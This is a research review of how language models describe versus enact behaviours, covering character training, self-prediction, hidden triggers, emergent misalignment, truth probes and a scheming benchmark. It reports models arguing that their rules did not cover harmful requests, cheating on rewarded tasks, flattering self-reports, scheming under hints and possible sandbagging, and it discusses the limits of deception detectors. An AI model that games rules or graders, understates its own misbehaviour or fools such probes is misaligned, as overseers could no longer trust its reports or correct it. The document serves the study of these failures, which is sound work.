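In 92% of the harmful answers from the models with the constitution, the reasoning beforehand included an argument that the rules didn't cover the request, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The same was true of 34% of the original model's harmful answers after the same training. The character training seems to have left the models still able to discuss their rules, and they used that ability to argue for exceptions. Reminding them of the constitution didn't bring their refusals back to the earlier level.

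Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded cheating on programming tasks, and the models with the constitution again learned to cheat. But they still cheated about half as often as the original model on a different kind of task, such as writing a thank-you note for a grader that counts words like "grateful". The preference for cheeses mostly survived both kinds of training, while the preference for America often weakened. The character lasted better in areas the rewards didn't cover. Giving reasons for the constitution's rules made little difference.

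### What a description can and can't replace

Descriptions worked best in these experiments when the model already knew how to produce the behaviour and only had to learn when to do so, as with Quokka's fixed phrase and Raccoon's opposites. Knowing how wasn't always enough, since picking out a name is also easy and Kakapo rarely did it. Descriptions could also influence a choice between two motives when later examples were consistent with both.

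Examples mattered more when the model had to apply a detailed rule, such as the charter's order of priority, or to keep to a rule that later training never used. Adding examples to the descriptions worked better than using descriptions alone, both for the invented chatbots and for the clerks. In either case, later examples or rewards could override the behaviour.

No model in these experiments had to write extended dialogue as a person with a complicated attitude. The resentful foreman from the first section is a harder case than Pangolin, because his resentment has to affect many small choices of wording. Training on essays about grudging apologies would probably improve a model's descriptions of them more than its attempts to write one, but this is a guess. To test it, researchers could train one copy of a model on essays about the foreman and another on the same amount of his dialogue,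 then ask both to write his apology in a situation neither had seen.

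## What models say they would do and what they do

A developer might ask a chatbot whether it would give up a correct answer under pressure, or break a company's rules if a customer insisted. The reply describes the Assistant character, but the model also writes the reply in that character. A character trained to be honest and steady is likely to say that it is, regardless of how it later behaves.

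The Assistant's answers to personality questionnaires predicted its decisions poorly, but those questions were about broad traits. A fairer test uses questions about the same situations in which researchers measure the behaviour.

### Predicted and measured rates

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran this kind of test on nine existing evaluations, which measured knowledge, sycophancy, demographic bias, cheating for points, lying under pressure and several kinds of misconduct by AI agents. The study covered nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Three ran both with and without reasoning, which makes 12 entries.

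The sycophancy evaluation is a good example of the method:

1. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of a range of exam subjects.
2. When it answers correctly, the user insists that a different option is right. The measured rate for a subject is the share of correct answers that the model then abandons.
3. In a separate conversation, the model reads a description of this situation and says how often out of 100 it would change its answer.
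4. The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across subjects.

The correlation shows whether a model predicts higher rates for the subjects in which it gives in more often, but not whether the predicted rates are accurate. Suppose a model abandons 10% of its correct answers in history, 20% in law and 30% in physics. Predictions of 40%, 50% and 60% would have a correlation of 1 with the actual rates, although each is 30 points too high.

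Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject. A constant prediction can't separate one subject from another, so it counts as a correlation of zero. When Blandfort and Pawar showed Llama the exact questions and the user's objections and asked for a prediction on each one, the correlation rose to 0.20. The average rate at which other models gave in was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.37, and it required no predictions from Llama.

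The table gives the average correlations for all the models.

| Source of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| The model on itself, from the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.43 |
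| Other models on themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.67 |

### Whether the answers are about the model itself

A model could reach a correlation of 0.24 without special knowledge of itself, by knowing how AI assistants usually behave and noticing which questions are hard. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If models had special knowledge of themselves, their predictions should have become worse. The correlation was 0.28, and the difference from 0.24 was not statistically significant.

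Models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. Predicting each model's behaviour from the average of what the other models had said about themselves gave a higher correlation, 0.35. Some of that advantage probably comes from averaging, which partly cancels out individual models' errors, so the first comparison is more informative.

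Models also showed no special self-knowledge when given their own records. When they saw their measured rates in some situations and predicted the rest, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with the measured rates. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 from the same records. This may be because it is a better forecaster, but in a further check, models predicted about as well from another model's record as from their own.

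These results mean little where models all behave alike, because there are few individual differences to predict. On the test of knowledge, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. The test of demographic bias, which asks for yes-or-no decisions on matters such as loans and parole, is more informative because about three-quarters of the variation was specific to a model. Even on that test, predictions made from the exact questions had the same correlation, 0.26, whether they were about the model itself or AI in general.

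Models showed some sign of knowing how they individually behave. Their predictions from the exact questions added a little to what other models' behaviour could explain (a partial correlation of 0.12), mainly for sycophancy and demographic bias. This isn't necessarily self-knowledge, because the predictions may reflect something in the questions that the other models' average behaviour didn't capture. Larger models' self-reports were not detectably better than smaller models', although the study couldn't rule out a small improvement.

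### Flattering answers

Models consistently gave more favourable answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, the rates they gave for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they worked from a description and 9 points lower when they had the exact questions. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they gave higher rates for themselves.

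One reason may be that models treat "Would you?" as a question about what they ought to do. In a follow-up with six of the models, 72% of answers were exactly zero when the question was about the model itself, compared with 49% when the same question was about AI in general. A model asked about itself typically stated a policy, such as "I would not", but when asked about a typical assistant, it estimated how much weight such an assistant gives to a confident user.

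Clearer descriptions of a behaviour could make a model deny more strongly that it would do it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted from a general description that it would cheat for points 75% of the time. When the description spelled out that this meant choosing a wrong answer to score more points, the model's prediction fell to zero.

A flattering answer can be the more accurate one, however. On the cheating test, predictions about AI in general were 31 points too high on average, while predictions about the model itself were 2 points too low. Across all the evaluations, the typical error was about the same for both questions (27 and 25 points). Asking about AI in general mostly removes the tendency to understate harm, but it doesn't make individual predictions more accurate.

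### Models that can name what they learned

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable result in *Tell me about yourself*. They trained models to behave in a particular way without telling them what the behaviour was, then asked them about it. One model learned from examples to choose the riskier of two options, neither of which was labelled as risky. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such models could answer "Risk-seeking" when asked about their predisposition. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), another model, trained on examples of insecure code, could say that it writes insecure code.

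This is the reverse of the Pangolin experiment, since the training supplied the behaviour and the model had to produce the description.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the experiments on open models. A model trained to take risks described itself correctly in every answer, and one trained to write insecure code did so in 82%. In the third experiment, the model learned to manipulate a user into saying a secret word without using the word itself. Its answers fitted the word 72% of the time for "ring" and 68% for "spring".

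Many of the questions made self-description easier by naming the trait. One asked, "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and allowed a one-word answer. But the models didn't simply admit to every bad trait they were asked about. When Bozoukov and colleagues added the internal pattern behind the risk-taking model's answers to a coding model, the coding model described its code as insecure only 18 to 22% of the time.

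### Why the two results differ

The two studies tested different kinds of behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained their models on many examples of one consistent habit. If Wang and colleagues are right, this training strengthened a concept the models already had, such as risk. Bozoukov and colleagues found support for this idea when they reproduced nearly all the self-descriptions by adding a single pattern to a model's internal activity. An ordinary tendency to give in more often on law than on physics may not correspond to a single concept that training has strengthened.

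The questions also differed. A model that usually takes risks can correctly call itself "risk-seeking" without knowing when it takes more risks, but it needs to know this to predict its rates. A model could truthfully say that it sometimes gives in to users and still predict rates that have zero correlation with its actual rates across subjects.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. For a choice of flat, the weights might set how much rent matters compared with distance from work. The models could report their weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. So a model can sometimes describe a learned preference in detail, at least when it has just been trained to have it, and having to give a number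 doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to accurate self-description.

A behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger is harder for a model to report. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model learned to do this almost perfectly, but was worse than the original model at answering questions about whether it had such a trigger. Betley and colleagues had better results on this task, so the failure isn't universal. Many ordinary faults are also conditional, such as giving in only when a user sounds confident, which may partly explain why models describe them badly.

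Models often fail to report even a deliberately trained behaviour when the question is open. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known behaviour. When asked general questions, such as whether they did anything unusual for certain prompts, Qwen3 models of three sizes named the behaviour less than 10% of the time. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, on many other models whose behaviours they knew. With the adapter, the largest of the three named its behaviour 77.3% of the time, and the smallest 37.7%. Many of these models therefore had the information but didn't report it by default.

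Models can be trained to predict their own replies. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had been trained on records of that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar used the same kind of training on Llama 3.3 70B. Its accuracy at predicting features of its next reply, such as the second word, rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its general tendencies barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Learning to predict a single reply evidently doesn't teach a model how it behaves across many situations.

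### Mentioning a behaviour or enacting it

A model with a hidden behaviour can also perform it instead of describing it. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained Qwen3 14B to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a certain marker. They wanted it to say in English that it sometimes switches to French, but some of their attempts made it speak French instead.

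To separate the two kinds of answer, the researchers wrote 168 matched pairs. Both answers in a pair respond to the same everyday question with the same content, but one mentions an attribute in plain English and the other enacts it. For example, if the question is why the Moon looks bright at night and the instruction is to answer as a Spanish person, the first answer says in English that in Spanish culture the Moon looks bright because it reflects sunlight, and the second says the same thing in Spanish. The pairs cover 14 attributes: five languages, six styles such as legal jargon and verse, and three characters (a pirate, a detective and a sports coach).

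They ran both answers through the original Qwen model, recorded its internal activity, and calculated a direction at each layer of the network:

mention-enact direction = average activity for mentioning answers − average activity for enacting answers

Because the answers in each pair have matching content, most of what they share should cancel out. Moving the model's activity along this direction should make it more likely to talk about an attribute in plain English and less likely to adopt it. In a check on the French model, the direction perfectly separated 18 English descriptions of the behaviour from 97 French replies, although the five languages in the pairs didn't include French.

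This is the most direct evidence so far that describing and enacting can look different inside a model, but it may mostly reflect language and style. Kutsyk and Zieliński themselves call the direction "Coherent-English". The resentful foreman's apology and an explanation of why it is grudging could both be in ordinary English, and the study does not show that the direction would separate them. A better test would use pairs of passages in the same plain style, one in which a character mentions his resentment and one in which he lets it show.

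### Why a question about a behaviour can trigger it

Kutsyk and Zieliński's method also uses a behaviour direction, which represents what the model learned in its extra training. They calculated it by comparing the model's activity just before it replied to its training prompts with its activity just before it replied to ordinary prompts. On its training prompts, the French model is about to answer in French at that point, and strengthening the direction makes French words more likely in reply to any question, including one about the model's habits.

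When they added this direction strongly during self-report questions, 99.8% of the replies were in French. In one of these French replies, the model denied having any unusual characteristics. It produced the behaviour while describing itself wrongly, the opposite of a foreman who announces his resentment but doesn't show it.

Their solution, SAR, trains an adapter for each model under investigation. The training has the model complete English sentences about its own habits, while pushing its activity towards the behaviour direction and limiting how far it moves towards enacting. Without the English sentences, 498 of 500 replies were in French. The limit on enacting, which is based on the matched pairs, also helped, and not only by preventing French replies. At the usual strength, removing it produced no French replies but reduced the share of replies that correctly described the behaviour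 in English from 16.6% to 5.2%.

### How much the reports revealed

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested SAR on eight models, seven with a hidden behaviour and one control without. They asked each model 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five replies described the right behaviour. For the control, the right answer was a harmless tendency towards thorough replies. SAR's average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for Shenoy and colleagues' adapter. SAR was also more consistent, with a success rate above 10% for every model, while the other adapter's rate was below 10% for three of the eight.

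Because each question gets five attempts, the success rate looks better than the individual replies. A model judged which replies were right, and people who checked a sample agreed with only 64% of those it had accepted. The model also classed 29% of all SAR's replies as describing a behaviour the model being tested didn't have, compared with 59% for the other adapter. Correction using the checkers' ratings raised SAR's figure to 35% and left the other at 59%. Even correct reports often included a made-up trigger for the behaviour.

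The training data alone can't explain the reports. Early in training, when the French model had barely learned to switch languages, SAR produced a correct report for at most 8% of the questions. Once the model had mostly learned the behaviour, the rate rose above 50%. Another model learned to give false answers to trivia questions and then gave false answers more widely. With SAR, it reported that it tended to say things that weren't true, which is a broader behaviour than its training examples showed.

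SAR needs the data used to train the behaviour and access to the model's internal activity, so an ordinary user can't apply it. It also hasn't been shown to work on behaviours learned through reinforcement learning.

### What a self-description is worth as evidence

When an ordinary chatbot says what it would do, its answer is best treated as a forecast about AI assistants in general, biased in the chatbot's favour. Developers who want to know where a model is most likely to misbehave would learn more from measurements of similar models. If they have none, they could show the model the exact situation and ask what a capable AI agent would do. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, answers to this question ranked situations about as well as the model's answers about itself, and were less likely to understate harm.

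A model's promise to behave well is especially weak evidence that it will, because models that later misbehave make the same promise. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) had a judge rate how firmly agents committed to following their rules before users put pressure on them. Every run scored at least 4 out of 5. Gemma later broke the rules in 2.9% of runs and GLM in 6.2%. The agents usually kept their promises, but the promises couldn't be used to predict which runs would fail.

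A model's admission deserves more attention than a denial because it goes against the usual bias. It still needs checking, since adapters that draw out admissions also produce many false ones. A developer can check an admission of writing insecure code by inspecting the code, but a denial such as "I would never do that" doesn't indicate where to look.

Observing a model in invented situations is not always a better way to predict its behaviour than asking it. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from a description of each evaluation, then measured what the tested models did in them. The correlation between behaviour in the new scenarios and in the original evaluation averaged only 0.14, but it was 0.56 for scenarios in which an agent could resort to blackmail, leak secrets or let someone die. In those cases, models shown the full original scenario had almost always predicted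 that they would do nothing wrong, and their predictions were 33 points too low on average.

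## Whether a played character changes what the model holds true

A model writing as Charles Darwin in 1882 may say that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether. The same model can explain, as the Assistant, that physicists abandoned this idea long ago. Darwin's line might be only dialogue, or playing Darwin might change what the model treats as true while it writes. We can't tell which from the text alone, because a faithful portrayal of Darwin would include the same line in either case.

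In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for a difference in the model's internal activity and in how it responds when a user disputes its claim. They use "belief" as shorthand for the results of these tests, without claiming that models literally have beliefs.

### Truth probes

As a model reads a statement, each layer turns the text into thousands of numbers. True and false statements tend to produce different patterns in these numbers, and a truth probe learns to tell them apart, much as the mention-enact direction separated two ways of writing about a trait.

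Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so a higher score means that the activity looks more like the activity for true statements. To compare models, they put the scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

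Suppose false statements average −2 and true ones average 2. A claim about the aether that scores −1 then has a calibrated score of 0.25, a quarter of the way from the false average to the true one. If the calibrated score rises to 0.30 after the model has learned to play Darwin, the shift is +0.05.

### Fifteen people from the past

The study used ten historical figures, among them Marie Curie, Machiavelli and Richard Nixon, and five invented types such as a Victorian spiritualist. Historical characters are useful here because it is fairly clear which modern facts they would have got wrong. For each one, a language model wrote 120 statements of each of several kinds. These are examples for Darwin:

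| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Light travels through the aether | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between two false claims, that the aether exists and that the Sun orbits the Earth, because they differ mainly in whether Darwin would have agreed with them. Comparing the aether with natural selection would not separate the effect of Darwin's opinions from that of modern science, since he accepted both but only natural selection is true. If playing Darwin moves the model's activity towards "true" for the aether claim but not for the orbiting Sun claim, the character's views have probably affected that activity.

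### Four ways to produce a character

Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B take on the characters in four ways:

- A prompt gave the character's name, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- Examples in context consisted of up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, which never named the character.
- Fine-tuning on dialogue trained the model on 300 questions with answers in the character's voice.
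- Open Character Training trained it on a written account of the character, on the character's replies and on the character's descriptions of itself.

The last method, from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), changes the Assistant's own personality. It starts with a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answers a set of questions while following the constitution, and training then moves the smaller model towards those answers and away from its own ordinary ones. Finally, the smaller model writes 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and is trained on those too.

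Maiya and colleagues made 11 personalities this way in each of three small models. When the models were told to drop any role-play and answer naturally, the trained personalities generally survived better than ones that came only from a prompt, and the final stage helped. In another test, the original Llama 3.1 8B wrote an ordinary first reply and the trained version continued from it. A classifier's score for identifying the personality in the continuation (where 1 is perfect) was 0.95 with the final stage and 0.79 without it. The classifier may have been responding to tone more than belief, so this shows a lasting change in manner but not necessarily in what the model treats as true.

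In the historical experiment, Llama answered questions about its identity (name, birthplace and occupation) in character 100% of the time when prompted, compared with 98.4% after fine-tuning on dialogue and 50.4% with 32 examples in context. A judge also rated how well its answers to open questions, such as what it would do as a ruler, fitted the character. Prompting scored 59 out of 100 and fine-tuning on dialogue scored 87. If the probe's reading doesn't change under these two methods, the reason can't be that the model failed to take on the character.

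### Emergent misalignment

For comparison, the study included models whose behaviour had worsened in general. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model trained only to write insecure code began to behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect it calls emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the effect largely disappeared when the same code was explained as being for a security course. The model therefore probably learned something the code implied about its author and carried it over to other subjects.

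The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a wider set of 48. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight models trained on 13 datasets. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which kinds they showed.

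Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, and 6% of its answers to open questions were then misaligned. This model had no historical character to play, so they tested it on 13 kinds of false claims, including denials of atrocities, conspiracy theories and harmless geography errors.

### What the models defended

The behavioural tests used a method from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). The researchers insert a false claim into the conversation as if the model had just said it. In one test, the user then replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, the user asks a question whose answer depends on the claim. A model judge decides whether the model stands by the claim in the first test and reasons from it in the second.

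| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Claims defended | Reasoned from the claim | Probe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on dialogue | 14% | 35% | +0.05 |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% | +0.12 |
| Bad medical advice (emergent misalignment) | 56% | 82% | +0.28 |

After fine-tuning on dialogue, the characters were fluent but backed down easily when challenged. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, Darwin asserts that the aether pervades space. When the user objects, he retracts the claim while staying in character, saying that he is "no physicist" and should not have spoken with such certainty. The misaligned model, challenged over its claim that Pol Pot's evacuation of cities did no harm, repeats the claim almost word for word.

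The model's modern knowledge affected how firmly its characters held their opinions, a subtler leak than a character repeating a conversation she couldn't have understood. The fine-tuned characters defended 65% of the claims from their period that are still true today, but only 14% of those that have turned out to be false. A real Darwin could not have known which claims would turn out to be false. His prompt describes him as modest and ready to admit uncertainty, which might explain why he retreated, but modesty should apply equally to everything he believes.

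Prompting changed the probe's scores without making the false claims look true. Scores fell for both kinds of false claim, but in all 15 personas they fell less for claims the character would have believed. Part of this effect doesn't depend on the particular character. With examples in context, the difference between the two kinds of claim was 0.88 on the probe's raw scale with facts about the right person, 0.67 with facts about the other personas, and about 0.35 with neutral encyclopaedia facts. So on Llama, facts about other historical figures produced about three-quarters of the effect. On the smaller Qwen3 8B, only facts about the right person produced the effect.

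### How comparable the three shifts are

The three probe shifts in the table measure different things. The +0.05 for dialogue is the rise in score for false claims the character believed. The +0.28 for emergent misalignment is the rise for the two most affected of the 13 kinds of claim (denials of atrocities and praise for the people responsible). The +0.12 for Open Character Training is how much more the scores rose for false claims the character believed than for those it would have rejected. It also comes from layer 30, where Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain text couldn't tell true statements from false ones in chat format.

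At layer 56, where the probe passed that check, the difference was +0.20 for Open Character Training and within 0.04 of zero for fine-tuning on dialogue. The nearest equivalent for emergent misalignment is about +0.27, which is the rise for the two worst kinds of claim minus the rise for plain factual errors. On this comparison, deliberate character training is much closer to emergent misalignment than it appears in the table.

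These figures also depend on the choice of probe. The researchers obtained them by retraining the probe on each altered model. When they used the original model's probe and scale, the difference for Open Character Training shrank to +0.04, while the rise for emergent misalignment grew to about +0.5. When they kept the original probe's weights but reset its scale for the altered model, the difference for Open Character Training was +0.39. The difference for Open Character Training was positive every time, so some shift is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

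The 56% also needs careful interpretation because it covers all 13 kinds of claim. The misaligned model stood by harmless falsehoods too, such as errors about capital cities, and Sturgeon and colleagues accept that this looks more like general rigidity than commitment to a misaligned outlook. But the model wasn't rigid about everything, as it defended only 35% of the true claims in the same test. Training on confident bad advice may have taught it to write as someone who says false things and sticks to them.

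More training doesn't explain why emergent misalignment had the larger effect. Llama trained on 7,049 examples of Ada Lovelace's dialogue, the same number as the misaligned model had of bad advice, defended 3.3% of her false beliefs, compared with 45.8% for the misaligned model in that test. The Lovelace model's probe shift was still +0.17, so the probe can move noticeably in a model that gives up nearly every claim when challenged.

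### Selecting a character or reshaping a worldview

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that figures like Darwin are already available in the model as roles, which prompts and dialogue can select without changing the model's knowledge of modern science. They argue that emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview by changing how it associates harm, authority and truth. On this account, Open Character Training falls in between. It made Llama's characters more attached to their period's errors and increased the rate at which they denied modern facts by 37.5 percentage points compared with the original model.

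One argument is that emergent misalignment changed which pattern of activity marks a statement as true. The similarity between the old and new probe directions, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, was 0.58, compared with 0.97 for fine-tuning on dialogue. But the 0.97 was measured at layer 30. At layer 56, the similarity was 0.82 for dialogue and 0.40 for Open Character Training, so Open Character Training changed the direction most, even though it supposedly falls between the other two methods. A changed direction is therefore weak evidence that a model's worldview has changed.

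There is also evidence that emergent misalignment works by selecting a character. Before any harmful training, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5 14B on identical replies after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and extracted the directions in which its internal activity differed. Blocking these directions during training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no such effect. Adding the extracted directions to the model without this training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

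The blocking also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so that result is weaker evidence than it looks. Adding the directions is better evidence, since the model misbehaved without any harmful training, though only one model was involved. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides similar evidence. The internal feature that did most to push a model towards misalignment responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activity before the training to partly predict how misaligned its answer to a question would become.

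These findings make it hard to defend a sharp line between selecting a character and reshaping a worldview. The two differ more clearly in when the character appears. A model speaks as Darwin because a prompt has asked for Darwin, whereas a misaligned model answers badly as the Assistant, without being asked to play anyone. Domingues and colleagues still regard the cause as contested. The rival explanations are based on what the data imply about their author and on the training process itself.

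### Probes that follow the conversation

A truth probe may respond to how plausible a claim is, or to what the surrounding text treats as true, rather than to anything like belief. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that even context irrelevant to a statement's truth often changed the probe's reading. Sturgeon and colleagues offer some evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that their probe was just detecting the character's opinions. The direction that separates what a character would accept from what it would reject was almost unrelated to the truth direction. For the models fine-tuned on dialogue, claims that scored higher on the probe were also somewhat more likely to survive a challenge.

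Other experiments have found that a conversation alone can reverse a probe's scores. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B a pre-written conversation in which it appeared to talk about the spiritual power of chakras and finally call itself a god. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about those claims fell from 78% to zero, and the probe began to score the false answers as more factual than the true ones. Its accuracy on basic science questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

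The reversal seems to come from the role the model is playing. In a conversation where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's reading switched back and forth as the speaker changed. A science fiction story on a similar theme had much less effect.

Slocum and colleagues used a system prompt to make a standard truth probe usually score a false claim as true, in the same Llama model that Sturgeon and colleagues used. They had another model write 20 prompts arguing for a claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and kept the most persuasive. Llama then used the false temperature in practical tasks, but it often stopped asserting the claim when given another model's counterarguments. After training on 40,000 invented documents that took the claim for granted, the model mostly kept asserting it despite the same counterarguments, unless the claim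 contradicted basic science.

The results may differ from the Darwin study's because of what the prompts contained. Slocum and colleagues argued for the particular claim, and Lampinen and colleagues' conversations included it as an assertion, while the Darwin prompt identified him and left the model to infer his views on light. Whatever the reason, a reversed probe reading does not by itself establish a lasting change, which is a problem for deception detectors that rely on such readings.

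The historical experiment also covered only two models. In Qwen3 8B, the characters defended 17% of their false beliefs after fine-tuning on dialogue and 42% after Open Character Training, compared with 43% for emergent misalignment. The methods rank in a similar order in both models, but two models are too few to show how that order changes with model size or the developer's training methods.

### Traits inside the model

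A truth probe is little help with a character like the foreman, whose resentment isn't a claim that can be true or false. In *From Representations to Behaviors* (July 2026), Zhang, Wang and Su looked instead for internal features connected with the Big Five traits. They wrote 500 pairs of reactions for each trait. Each pair described two reactions to the same situation, one typical of a person high on the trait and the other of a person low on it. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into many separate features, to find features that were active for one kind of reaction and mostly inactive for the other.

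For each trait, they strengthened or weakened one chosen feature in an 8-billion-parameter model while it advised people on realistic problems. The model had to explain its reasoning and pick an option. The table shows how often it picked an option typical of someone high on the trait, with results from a persona prompt for comparison.

| Trait | Unchanged model | Feature strengthened / weakened | Prompt for high / low trait |
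|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71% | 78% / 63% | 76% / 61% |
| Conscientiousness | 87% | 90% / 83% | 86% / 82% |
| Extraversion | 45% | 66% / 40% | 57% / 21% |
| Neuroticism | 21% | 44% / 10% | 22% / 13% |
| Openness | 52% | 54% / 52% | 62% / 40% |

The features changed the advice in the expected direction for all five traits, though barely for openness. Their effect was far larger than the prompt's for neuroticism, but smaller for extraversion and openness. Strengthening the features also changed the model's performance on tests of social ability. More extraversion, for instance, made it better at expressing itself and worse at managing details. Zhang, Wang and Su compare these changes with findings about people, but a match is easier to find after seeing the results than to predict.

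In the earlier steering experiments on risk-taking, patterns from descriptions of risk-takers changed models' descriptions of themselves but not their choices. The features here came from reactions to particular situations, which may be why they affected choices. The task was also easier to influence, since recommending a bold option to someone else is closer to describing boldness than to acting boldly. The results are good evidence that this model has internal features that can link a trait to its choices. They don't establish that a persona prompt works through those features, or that the model could use them to write a convincing character.

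### Two senses of closing the gap

"Closing the gap" between describing and enacting a behaviour can mean a better performance, in which the character's words and choices fit the description more closely. It can also mean that the model comes to rely on the character's beliefs or values even when it is not playing that character.

Many users want the model to play a character without adopting the character's beliefs. A trainee teacher needs a simulated Raphael who sticks to his faulty subtraction, but if the same model later marks the class's homework, it should subtract correctly. A developer shaping the Assistant wants more than an honest manner, which is of little use if the model doesn't act honestly when it handles someone's files.

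The higher rate for Open Character Training, 62%, may just mean that the model had become better at playing Darwin, because Sturgeon and colleagues left the character's prompt in place during the tests and a faithful Darwin should defend the aether. To find out whether the model relied on Darwin's physics, they could remove the prompt and ask the trained model to solve a problem about light as the Assistant. If it used the aether there, the training would have changed more than its portrayal of Darwin.

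One of the personalities that Maiya and colleagues trained into Llama 3.1 8B was a saboteur, whose constitution called for plausible but misleading advice. After this training, the model's score on a general-knowledge exam fell from 67% to 54%. The model may have lost some of its knowledge, or it may have kept the knowledge and answered as a saboteur would.

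## What role-play can and cannot show about safety

Safety researchers often have a model play a liar or a saboteur, because waiting for one to lie or sabotage in earnest would be slow and could be dangerous. They then have to decide what they can conclude from the performance. Four conclusions are tempting:

- A model that can describe a harmful behaviour but plays it badly can't do it.
- A model that plays a harmful behaviour well would also do it unprompted.
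- Played misbehaviour is a fair substitute for real misbehaviour in tests of safety tools.
- A model that plays a good character well is safe.

Each of these depends on assumptions that a performance can't confirm by itself.

### When the harmful character is unconvincing

Suppose a model accurately explains how a fraudster wins a victim's trust, but the fraudster it writes would fool nobody. Anyone who concludes that the model couldn't commit fraud is assuming that it wrote the most convincing fraudster it could, and that writing one takes the same skills as committing fraud.

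A model that plays a fraudster badly may be capable of playing one better. Jun and colleagues made villains more faithful to their profiles by amplifying the immoral parts, without teaching the models anything new. Marks and colleagues compare a model's mistakes to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known the right figure, or may have used the number for something unrelated, such as a coded message. A reader can't tell from the line alone whether the author knew the right figure.

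*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a case with two possible explanations. Gemma 3 27B received a multiple-choice question about viruses, along with a statement that the right answer would help the user build a bioweapon and an instruction to reply with a single letter. It often chose a wrong answer and then said that it was deliberately obstructing the user. Gemma may have been refusing while still following the instruction to give one letter, without trying to deceive anyone. Or it may have been trying to deceive the user but unable to leave out the admission, in which case a larger model might succeed.

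One way to separate inability from reluctance is to give the model increasing help. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) did this for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that the model's developers or users don't want. It has 400 scenarios for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Each scenario has a harmless task that the agent can complete honestly, and the researchers varied how much guidance the agent received about pursuing a hidden goal. With a light hint, Qwen models schemed in nearly every scenario. OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints to reach similarly high rates, so a tester who stopped at light hints would have underestimated what they could do.

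The assumption about skills is also doubtful. Writing a believable fraudster takes skill with dialogue, while falsifying a company's accounts takes knowledge of accounting, and a model could have either without the other. A test of whether a model can cause a particular harm should therefore measure the skills that harm requires.

A model's failure to produce a behaviour is better evidence that it can't if the failure persists despite strong hints, in several prompt formats and after some training. Even then, the model might be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Smith and colleagues include sandbagging among the kinds of deception a detector would need to catch.

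### When the harmful character is convincing

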